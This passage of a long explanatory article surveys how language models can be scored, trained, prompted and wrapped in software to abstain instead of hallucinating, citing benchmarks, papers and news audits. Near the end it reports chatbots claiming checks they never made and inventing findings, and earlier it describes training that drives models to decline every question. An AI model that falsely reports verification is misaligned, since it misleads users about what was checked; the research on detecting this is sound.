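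Soon after the first version of the paper appeared, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected that AI companies have no economic incentive to fix the problem, as Tangermann reports in *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*. Cost is one reason to take his objection seriously, since the check in the *Nature* experiment needs three runs of the model for every question. But Google has evidently found it worthwhile to make its recent models guess much less, which is evidence against the strongest version of his claim.

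### What has changed in scoring

Human exams have penalized wrong answers for decades. India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, has done so, as did the American SAT in earlier years. The practice is spreading slowly in AI. Anthropic's early 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a net score with an error penalty of 1.

The clearest change on a major leaderboard is in the overall index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on October 27. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for non-hallucination. The test's rubric is only partly open, because the prompt doesn't state how much worse an error is than declining.

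Even a weight of 5% can change the ranking when scores are close. A model that cut its hallucination rate from 57% to 4% without losing accuracy would gain about 2.7 points, and in October only one point separated the first two models on the index. But on much of the rest of the index, a model that admits it can't do a task still scores the same as one that submits a wrong result. A programming test worth 15% gives zero to any attempt that fails an essential check, and a scientific test worth another 15% passes a task only if every part succeeds. Academic questions graded on accuracy make up a further 10%.

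The 5% also has an odd side effect. If non-hallucination means 100% minus the hallucination rate, then AA-Omniscience contributes

10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate)

This scoring works sensibly for a model that gets half the questions right and declines the rest, since one more guess raises its expected score only if the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. But the scoring can also lower a model's total when it answers more questions correctly. A model with an accuracy of 79% and a hallucination rate of 57%, which are roughly Claude Fable 5.2's figures, scores 10.05 points. If it then correctly answers a further 1% of the questions, all of which it used to decline, its accuracy rises to 80%. Its hallucination rate also rises, to 60%, because the same number of wrong answers is now a larger share of the questions it doesn't get right. Its total falls to 10.01. The net score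 that Artificial Analysis also publishes doesn't have this flaw, because an extra right answer always raises it.

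## Training and instructing models to decline

Better scoring would give developers a reason to make models abstain, but they would still need a method. Some methods train the model further. Others leave its weights unchanged and either change the prompt or add software that withholds some answers. A method that prevents wrong answers may also suppress right ones, and it may work only on questions like those its designers developed it on.

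### Fine-tuning on what a model doesn't know

The most direct approach is to find the questions a model can't answer and train it to decline them. *R-Tuning* (2023) did this with models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Its main version trains a model to express its uncertainty along with its answer. A variant trains the model to decline outright, and models trained this way declined unanswerable questions at a very high rate.

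Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a version of R-Tuning as a baseline. They had a model answer each training question 256 times, with some randomness in how it generated its answers. If all 256 answers were wrong, they replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". They then trained the model to reproduce the answers in the edited data.

This method is known to make models decline too often. Across four sets of factual questions, wrong answers from Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 61.4% to 11.3%, but right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 9.8%. On school maths problems, which were not in the training data, a model trained this way declined to answer 91.3% and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% right for the original model.

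Many of the model's abstentions on maths questions may have been justified, because fine-tuning had evidently damaged its ability to do maths. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions, with no "I don't know" in the data, cut maths accuracy to 16.3%.

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) offers another explanation for why models decline too often. Developers choose which questions the model should decline before training begins, but the model's knowledge then changes. In one experiment, Llama 3 8B improved on 69% of the questions it had initially got right less than half the time. Fixed labels would keep teaching it to decline some questions it had since learned to answer.

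### A reward for each of three outcomes

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels, because it scores the answers that the model gives at each point in training. Most of the experiments here use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several replies to the same question, software scores each one, and training makes the replies with above-average scores more likely. The size of each adjustment depends on the reply's advantage:

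advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

If the reward only distinguishes right answers from everything else, a wrong answer and "I don't know" get the same score, so the model does not learn to say "I don't know" instead of answering wrongly. Wei and colleagues instead gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

They also tried other rewards for abstaining. Under the scoring rule given earlier, a reward of r for abstaining puts the threshold at (1 + r)/2. Llama 3.1 8B, answering questions with the help of retrieved documents, moved in the expected direction:

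| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model got 48.8% right and 43.5% wrong before training. Some of the improvement after training comes from reinforcement learning in general, because the same training with a two-way reward gave 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong. Compared with the two-way reward, the three-way reward reduced right answers by 3.7 points and wrong answers by 20.1 points. Averaged over four question sets, three of them not used in training, the reductions were 7.8 and 28.9 points. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good.

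The training did not harm the model's performance in maths, where its accuracy was 84.6%, but abstaining barely carried over. The model declined only 2.7% of the maths problems and got 12.7% wrong, so it still answered about five in six of the problems it failed to solve.

### When the reward goes wrong

A three-way reward can also teach a model to decline everything. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of this kind caused excessive abstention early in training, from which the model did not recover. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this could happen. If a model answers with probability a, the reward changes its tendency to answer by an amount proportional to a(1 − a), which is close to zero once the model has almost stopped answering. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which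 should pull it back, but the penalty's effect is multiplied by the same factor and also fades.

Two conditions for this collapse are that answering every question loses points on average and that the same parameters control whether the model answers each question. The model can then learn to decline even the questions it should answer. As it does, its average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. Within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. The proofs cover simplified models, and Wei and colleagues' models did not collapse, so collapse is a risk of the method, not a certainty.

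GRPO can also give a model the same training signal whether the penalty for an error is small or large. Suppose a group contains four wrong answers and four abstentions, and abstentions score 0. If an error costs 1 point, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are −1 for wrong answers and +1 for abstentions. If an error costs 9 points, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the advantages are again −1 and +1.

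*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is why an earlier attempt to train one model to follow different thresholds failed. In its method, the prompt states a target accuracy t, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which makes t the threshold. The method drops the division by the standard deviation so that larger penalties have larger effects. Very large penalties would then dominate the training, so the method gradually shrinks all three rewards for high targets. This leaves the best decision unchanged because the three rewards are multiplied by the same number.

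They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths and factual questions and tested it on eight benchmarks, including science questions and AA-Omniscience. As the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. The model responded to the target, unlike the small models in Moon's experiment, but missed the 90% target by nine points. Correct answers fell from roughly 55% to 41% of all questions, and wrong answers fell from roughly 26% to 10%.

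Other methods vary the reward from question to question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that use search. It gives a larger reward for abstaining on questions the model is unlikely to get right, and adjusts that reward if the model starts declining too much or too little. *TIAR* (2026) also adapts to the question's difficulty, so the user doesn't have to state a level of risk.

### A reward for honest confidence

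Instead of teaching a model when to decline, developers can teach it to report an accurate confidence and let other software decide. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

reward = c − (q − c)²

The subtracted term is the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

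p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × (−q²) = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. With p = 0.6, reporting 60% earns 0.36 on average, and reporting 90% earns 0.27. An honest report earns p² on average, which is larger for answers more likely to be right, so the reward also encourages the model to give its best answer.

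Some other proper scoring rules lack that second property and can reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose. With a logarithmic rule, an answer honestly reported with 50% confidence would score about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer reported with 0% confidence would score 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on questions that require combining facts from several passages, after removing some of the passages. They compared reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers.

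| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, familiar questions | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| RLCR, familiar questions | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary reward, six other datasets | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR, six other datasets | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Reporting honest confidence barely reduced accuracy, and confidence scores ranked right answers above wrong ones almost as well on new subjects. Calibration transferred only partly. A calibration error of 0.21 is large enough to make a fixed confidence threshold unreliable. With an AUROC of 0.68, any threshold strict enough to remove most errors would also remove many right answers.

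Che and colleagues recommend this approach because a model that must always state a confidence can't end up declining every question. The same trained model can also serve users with different thresholds. But the approach has weaknesses. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) points out that a right answer stated with 0% confidence receives a reward of 0, the same as a wrong one, and proposes a reward that is always higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) finds that training accuracy and calibration with a single reward can put the two in conflict. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model learns only from the confidence values it happens to state during training, so a model that always states 95% gets no signal that 40% would have received a higher reward.

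### A reward for explaining what is missing

Abstaining is more useful if the model also tells the user what information to supply. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to do this. They first fine-tuned it on 4,600 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on maths problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable.

For an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, and a correct explanation of what was missing earned another 0.7. A second model compared the explanation with a reference. For an answerable problem, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1. Using the correct format earned a further point.

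| | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined with correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Original model with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

Abstain-R1 declined more unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, which declined 52.2%. Compared with the original model, it also answered more questions correctly and made only slightly more false abstentions. The third row shows the trade-off better, because training without unanswerable questions produced 10 points more right answers and almost no false abstentions. Putting five examples in the prompt achieved most of the improvement in abstention without any training.

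On the main test, whose questions came from the same sources as the fine-tuning examples, abstention on unanswerable questions rose by 59 points. On two benchmarks the model had never seen, it rose by about 10 and 9 points. The skill carries over, but much of the 59-point gain seems to depend on familiar kinds of question.

The reward also teaches the model to abstain only when a question is defective, not when it doesn't know the answer. If a problem is sound but too hard for the model, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" loses a point, so the model has an incentive to guess rather than admit the gap in its knowledge. Liang and colleagues had good reason to add that penalty, since false abstentions rose to 36.2% without it.

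The main experiments with all these rewards used open models with at most about 30 billion parameters. The drop in Gemini's guessing isn't evidence for any one of these methods. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a score that penalises errors, but that isn't evidence that the company uses a similar reward in training.

### Payoffs and norms in the prompt

Prompting requires far fewer resources than training, and a system prompt alone raised abstention on AbstentionBench. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, require the model to state its confidence, tell it the payoff for each outcome, and give it five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." The payoffs are typically +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, so answering has a higher expected payoff than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 0.7.

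Their test measures false abstentions directly. Whenever a model abstains, they ask again and insist on a best guess, which reveals whether it has withheld a right answer. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts:

| Method | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53.3% | 99.4% |
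| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22.0% | 46.8% |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 56% | 32.3% | 82.2% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% | 80.8% |

I-CALM prevented many errors but withheld about one right answer in five. That is much better than the bare instruction to admit uncertainty, which withheld more than half of the right answers and made Llama 3 8B decline 99.8% of the questions. Compared with simply declining whenever the model's stated confidence fell below a cut-off, I-CALM did better on Llama 3 8B, slightly better on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and slightly worse on GPT-5 mini.

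The models do not seem to work out the best decision from the payoffs. In a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for an error from 1 to 100, so GPT-5 mini should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure. The error rate among its answers stayed at about 42%. When they instead raised the payoff for abstaining from 0.4 to 40, abstaining was always the better choice, but the model still gave about two-thirds of its right answers. The payoffs seem to work as a hint that abstaining is welcome, and a developer can't rely on them to set a precise threshold.

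The hint carries over to other subjects and models. In 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set, the full prompt separated errors from right answers better than payoffs alone did. The commercial models tested were small and inexpensive. Every question had a known answer, so the results don't cover defective questions.

### Conformal abstention

Software outside the model can also decide which answers to withhold, as the classifier built on the commit-abstain circuit does. Conformal abstention sets the cut-off with a statistical method that comes with a guarantee. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, use this procedure:

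1. Put n questions with known answers to the model and give each reply an uncertainty score, for example one based on its token probabilities.
2. Choose the share of questions that the model should answer, such as half, and set the cut-off so that this share of the n replies falls below it.
3. Give a new reply to the user only if its score is no higher than the cut-off. Otherwise, print "I don't know".

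The first guarantee is that the chance of answering a new question will be at least the chosen share, and at most 1/(n + 1) above it. The second concerns the answers the user receives:

P(right, given that the model answers) ≥ share of right replies kept × accuracy before abstaining ÷ (chosen share + 1/(n + 1))

The two hypothetical models from earlier, Flat and Sharp, would each get 600 of 1,000 questions right if they answered them all. If Sharp answers only half the questions and keeps 450 of its 600 right replies, the bound is about 0.75 × 0.6 ÷ 0.501, or 90%. Flat's confidence is unrelated to whether its replies are right, so it keeps only half of its right replies and the bound is about 60%. A valid guarantee can still be very weak, because the bound depends on how well the confidence score separates right replies from wrong ones.

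It also covers averages, not individual answers. A model that is right 90% of the time overall could be right 99% of the time about geography and 50% about medicine. It also assumes exchangeability, meaning the new question must be like a random draw from the same pool as the n test questions. A new subject or a new kind of unanswerable question breaks that assumption. The proof also treats the accuracy measured on the n questions as exact, although it is only an estimate.

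Xu and colleagues built an uncertainty score from changes in a model's internal activity between layers. On six datasets, its AUROC with Gemma 3 4B ranged from 0.71 to 0.86, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for a score based on token probabilities. Answers that passed the cut-off were right 75.0% of the time on average. But they fitted the score and the cut-off on questions from the same datasets they tested on, and used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well the score would work on unfamiliar subjects or with a leading model.

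### Stopping a model that is reasoning about a defective question

Reasoning models often write that a problem lacks information and then answer it anyway. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, use those remarks as a signal to stop reasoning. They compared reasoning about 400 well-posed maths problems with reasoning about the same problems with some information removed, and collected 102 phrases that suggest information is missing, such as "impossible to determine".

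Models use some of these phrases even on sound problems, so the method first measures how often each model normally uses them. Every 250 tokens, it divides the number of phrases so far by the length of the text, and it records the highest value for each sound problem. It then sets the limit so that about 95% of these values fall below it, with the aim of stopping the model on no more than 5% of sound problems. When the phrase rate on a new problem exceeds the limit, the software halts the model and can print an abstention or ask the user for the missing detail.

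The guarantee again requires exchangeability, but Xie and colleagues deliberately tested the method where that assumption fails. They set the limits on one collection of school maths problems and applied them to four other tests, three of which contained quite different problems. Across 12 open models, this rule and a related one stopped the models on 0.8% to 5.5% of sound problems and 47% to 75% of defective ones. When prompted to answer only if confident, or to criticise unreasonable problems, the models abstained on at most about 15% of defective problems.

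The method therefore loses few right answers, and it needs no examples of defective questions from the new subject. But it requires access to the model's written reasoning and can't detect doubt that doesn't appear there. It also misses many short replies that end before the first check.

Probes of internal activity were more fragile than counting phrases. With limits set on the same school problems, a probe of Qwen3 14B wrongly stopped about 40% of the sound problems in two of the tests, while counting phrases wrongly stopped about 6%.

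## Claims whose evidence lies outside the model

A model can't settle some questions from memory, however well it judges what it knows. It needs the text of a contract to determine whether the contract allows early termination, and today's news to determine whether a minister resigned this morning. For such questions, "I cannot verify this" literally means that the evidence the model has at that moment doesn't settle the claim.

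### Supported, contradicted and not settled

Evidence can support a claim, contradict it or leave it unsettled. For example, if a situation requires 90% certainty, a claim is supported when the available evidence makes it at least 90% likely, contradicted when it is at most 10% likely, and unsettled in between. The verdict depends on the evidence as well as the claim, so new evidence can change it.

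Take the claim that Zohran Mamdani is the mayor of New York, which has been true since January 2026.

| Evidence available to the model | Right verdict |
|---|---|
| Training text that ends in early 2025, when Eric Adams was mayor | Not settled |
| A reliable report from today that calls Mamdani the mayor | Supported |
| A reliable report from today that calls someone else the mayor | Contradicted |

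A model in the first row may reply that the claim is false because the mayor is Eric Adams. But the old text only shows who was mayor in early 2025, so Mamdani could be mayor now. The model also has reason to expect a change, since an election was due in November 2025. It should say how recent its information is, as with the earlier question about *Game of Thrones* and Netflix.

The mistake is to treat silence in old text like silence in today's news. Let r be the chance that the model would have come across a report of an event if the event had happened, and assume that nobody reports events that didn't happen. If the model has seen no report, then

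P(event happened | no report) = prior × (1 − r) ÷ [prior × (1 − r) + 1 − prior]

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 50%, and r is the chance of finding a report of the event if the claim is true. For a thorough search of today's news, r might be 0.95, so finding no report lowers the probability to about 5% and contradicts the claim. If the model has only training text that ended before the event, r is 0, so finding no report leaves the probability at 50% and the claim unsettled.

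### Denials of real events

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made almost exactly this mistake. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked it whether Keir Starmer had banned Mamdani from the UK. Grok correctly said no, but attributed an invented quotation to Mamdani. When Full Fact asked again after publishing a fact check, Grok dropped the quotation but claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York, most likely because its training text ended before he took office. On another occasion, Grok wrongly said that the party Reform UK had not promised to keep free prescriptions in Wales.

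More often, a model implies that nothing has changed by naming the previous holder of an office. In an early BBC test, ChatGPT answered that Rishi Sunak was still prime minister and Nicola Sturgeon still first minister of Scotland, according to the technology news site DIGIT. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* reports that in a larger 2025 study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini were all slow to reflect that Francis was no longer pope.

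A model that finds a source can still give outdated information if it ignores the source's date. Josh Bersin's *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (2025) reports that Copilot, when asked whether to worry about bird flu, said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006.

### Answering from a supplied text

The simplest case is a question that comes with a document. A model can still fail here by answering from memory when the document doesn't contain the answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Worlds*, test for this by changing the names:

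1. The model answers the question from the original text.
2. Software replaces the names and dates in both the question and the text with invented ones of the same type, and does this three times with different replacements.
3. The model answers each altered version, and the software translates any invented names in its answers back to the originals.
4. The user gets the original answer only if at least two of the three translated answers agree with it. Otherwise the model abstains.

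A model has no memorized facts about an invented name, so if its answer stays the same when an invented name replaces the real one, the answer probably comes from the text. One question asked what position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season, but the passage said only that he had spent much of his career as a winger. The model answered "winger", and five samples of its reasoning all agreed. When Bale's name was replaced with "Orin Vael" or "Casen Drel", the model replied that the text gave no information. Only one of the three altered versions still produced "winger", so the method abstained.

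The researchers tried the method on three models. These are the results for GPT-5.1 on FaithEval, a set of questions whose texts don't support an answer, and MIRAGE, where the questions are answerable:

| Method | FaithEval: declined | MIRAGE: declined | MIRAGE: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 5.1% | 0.6% | 91.3% |
| Prompt that encourages abstention | 38.7% | 5.8% | 85.9% |
| Separate check that the text is sufficient | 70.7% | 49.6% | 44.7% |
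| Twin Worlds | 70.1% | 0.5% | 93.0% |

Twin Worlds catches about as many unsupported answers as the sufficiency check, but doesn't decline half of the answerable questions. Unfamiliar names make some models decline by default, as the experiments on Gemma showed, but the low refusal rate on MIRAGE indicates that GPT-5.1 still answers questions about invented people when the text contains the answer.

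In the table, accuracy on answerable questions rises from 91.3% to 93.0%, but the method as described can only withhold answers, so it can't have caused this rise. Some other difference between the two runs, such as the wording of the prompt, must be responsible, and may also explain part of the improvement on FaithEval.

The improvement was also much smaller on FEVER, a dataset of claims and evidence whose "Not Enough Info" label corresponds to the third verdict. FEVER includes both claims that the evidence settles and claims that it doesn't, which makes it closer to real use. GPT-5.1's accuracy there rose only from 62.6% to 65.5%, and a rival method reached 66.9%. On 200 especially hard unanswerable questions, Twin Worlds declined 71%, compared with 9% for a method that checks whether repeated answers agree. But the researchers had selected those questions partly because repeated answers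 did agree on them, so that method was bound to do badly.

A test that checks whether the text supports an answer will also reject correct answers the model gives from memory. This is appropriate when a user asks what a contract says, but it is a false abstention when the user just wants the fact. The test also can't detect a false document, so a model that faithfully repeats a fabricated article will pass.

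*RefusalBench* (2025) damages the material instead of disguising it. It starts with 100 short questions that all the leading models in the study answered correctly with the original material, then alters them in controlled ways. A second set of 1,506 items uses several documents per question. The study tests more than 30 model versions, each of which must either answer or give a code for what is wrong. An abstention counts as correct only if the code matches the actual defect.

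With this design, a model's failures can't be attributed to the difficulty of the original question, and a model gets no credit for declining for the wrong reason, which models often do. But the list of codes indicates that the model may decline, which an ordinary user's prompt doesn't do. The labels are also imperfect. The human pass rate was 93.1% for the short questions and 88.3% for the set with several documents, so small differences between models on either set mean little.

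### What a search does to abstention

When a question comes without a document, the model may have to search for one. Earlier arithmetic put the value of searching well above that of abstaining, on the assumption that an answer can be found. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when no answer can be found, as with the question of who will be president of the United States in 2075.

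The study used about 1,200 questions, half of them unanswerable, and matched the two halves for length and subject. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" is unanswerable because Georgia could be the country or the American state. Its answerable partner names the country. Nine models answered the questions both without search and with a tool that allowed up to ten Wikipedia searches per question.

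Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper gives these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative figures.

One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of the fall, with its abstention rate dropping from 60.8% to 27.5% when search was added. The average for the other eight models went from 52.7% to 50.2%, while their accuracy on answerable questions rose by nearly 13 points. The stronger result is that all the models did poorly on ambiguous questions like the one about Georgia, abstaining only 28% of the time without search and 22% with it.

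The search results made a much larger difference. Xie and colleagues had another model sort the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. The models abstained on only 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when all the evidence seemed to support an answer, and on 89% to 99% when all of it indicated that there was no answer. Some of that gap may come from the questions themselves, since a famous unsolved problem is easy to recognise and also has pages that call it unsolved. But it is plausible that the retrieved evidence also affects whether models abstain. People write about what they know, and few pages say that something is unknown. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer.

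A model that finds no answer can easily conclude that it hasn't searched enough. With up to 19 searches allowed, o4-mini's accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven, but it abstained less and less often on unanswerable ones. More reasoning had little effect on either. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high lowered its abstention rate by 1.2 points, or about seven questions, and nearly tripled the cost per correct response.

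Prompting can easily make models abstain more often. In six of the models, an instruction that abstaining was acceptable raised abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points. Adding examples of good abstentions raised abstention to 63.4%, with a 1.8-point loss in accuracy. Both increases in abstention are several times larger than the harm that search did to most models. Putting ten documents in the search collection that stated the questions had no answer helped less, perhaps because the search tool ranked those documents low. The study used models that are now well behind the leaders and questions from existing benchmarks, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current products.

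Search also exposes a model to bad evidence. Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, a Washington Post investigation found AI-generated voter guides with fictional races, misidentified candidates and wrong congressional districts. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Are Making Up US Election Races* (2026) reports that some chatbots had repeated misinformation from websites that were themselves AI-generated. A model that trusts such a website can judge a false claim to be supported. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study of political fact-checking, which concluded that a curated database of evidence was the most promising remedy. Such a database helps only with claims that somebody has already checked.

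### Claims that nobody has checked yet

From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters asked three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok neutral questions about viral claims just before publishing their own fact checks, and asked again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after.

Many of these claims concerned images. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said that an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane was real. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite error when it dismissed real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. In each case the model probably didn't have enough evidence to tell, but it answered "real" or "AI-generated" instead of saying that it couldn't verify the claim.

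Published evidence often helped, and every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself once the fact check was online. But in five of the six later errors, a model repeated its earlier mistake, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did about the market fire.

Full Fact doesn't give the total number of answers, so the 39 errors can't be converted into a failure rate. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. The first point is fair, at least for the two older models. The second is weaker, because Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when more evidence was online than the models had at first.

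In October 2026 the charity Full Fact published a more systematic test, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes admitting uncertainty and limitations, and timeliness includes recognising that knowledge may be out of date.

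Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots repeatedly failed to say when an answer was uncertain. They presented old information as current, or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Several also gave a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. Either mistake can be serious for someone trying to find out what they are entitled to.

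A chatbot can avoid both without abstaining, by dating a figure or adding "in England" to a rule about England.

### How often chatbots decline news questions

News audits mostly count errors, but a 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, also reported on abstention. NewsGuard (2025) tested ten leading chatbots with questions about provably false claims in the news. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The rates ranged from 10% for Claude and 17% for Gemini to 40% for ChatGPT and 57% for Inflection's Pi. Euronews (2025) reports that NewsGuard also found the chatbots no longer declined to answer when they lacked enough information.

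Those figures may make the change look worse than it is. When chatbots stop declining, they can produce both more falsehoods and more correct debunkings, but the falsehood rate doesn't count the debunkings. NewsGuard also asks about claims chosen because they are false, so 35% isn't the error rate for ordinary news.

The study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union used more ordinary questions. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, according to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025). Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had factual inaccuracies.

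Chatbots still make many errors in newer tests. In May 2026 the evaluation company Forum AI reported on more than 3,100 news questions put to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The study also found that 90% of election answers failed, but that figure counts bias and poor choice of sources as well as factual errors.

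Neither number shows how many of the wrong answers should have been abstentions, or how many questions the chatbots declined. An audit can easily record how often a model abstains separately from how often it is right, as the Open Data Institute (ODI) does in CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark of more than 22,000 questions about British government information.

### False reports of having checked

A model can also misreport what it did to reach an answer. It may say that it consulted a source, ran a test or looked at a file when it hadn't. In Full Fact's trial, ChatGPT was asked about a video of a fire near Glasgow Central station. It said that the video "matches footage first posted by Israeli outlet N12 on October 26, 2024", and named a street in Tel Aviv. The comparison it reported can't have taken place, or at least can't have had that result.

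In another case, some models apparently never saw the images they described. Full Fact asked chatbots about an AI-generated picture of a rally in Wigan. Grok said the rally was real, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the picture as the back of a bus, and ChatGPT said it was a car boot sale in East Lancashire. OpenAI objected to the trial, saying the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the images or videos themselves. That may well explain the wrong answers, but a model that couldn't open the link should still have said that it couldn't see the picture.

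Most false reports are less explicit. A summary implies that the model has read the work, and a citation implies that the source contains the claim. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an academic asking Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written about poetry workshops on environmental change. Claude replied that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the study hadn't looked at memory. He noticed the error only because the paper was his, and remarks that a figure like 27% makes a sentence feel checked. TechSpot also reports that chatbots in the broadcasters' study often gave links that didn't match the sources they cited.

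Training plausibly explains why models report checks they never made. People often describe their checks in writing, and a model can imitate those descriptions without checking anything. Rewards based only on the final answer do not correct this.

A false report does the same damage to a statement of verification as a guess does to an answer. In both cases the user can't tell the grounded statement from the groundless one, so the groundless ones reduce the value of them all. Suppose that a model's answers are right 95% of the time when it has really checked them and 60% of the time when it hasn't. If a share h of its "I checked this" statements are true, the answers that carry the statement are right with probability

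0.95h + 0.60(1 − h)

The probability is 95% if every report is true and 77.5% if half are. A user who needs to be 90% sure can rely on the statement only if h, the share of reports that are true, is at least 0.86, which means that no more than about one report in seven can be false.

An abstention can also mislead, even though it sounds cautious, if the model says "I searched and found no confirmation" without having searched. In the earlier example, a thorough search that found nothing lowered the probability of an event from 50% to about 5%. If the model never ran the search, the probability is still 50%, but a user who believes the report will put it at about 5% and treat an unsettled claim as contradicted.

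When a model works with tools, its explicit reports of what it did are easy to audit. Ordinary software runs the searches and opens the files, so it can keep a log, and a product could check "I searched" against that log before the user sees the reply. But the log can't show whether the model used what it opened. A model may open the right article and still answer from memory. Only a test of the answer itself would reveal this, such as changing the names in the article and seeing whether the answer changes.

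## Consistency across repeated and reworded questions

Comparing a model's answers to repeated or reworded questions can expose errors even when there is no document to alter. A model that is guessing often gives a different answer the next time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Kalai's birthday.

### Three kinds of inconsistency

A model can be inconsistent in three ways:

- It answers the same question differently when someone asks it again with an identical prompt.
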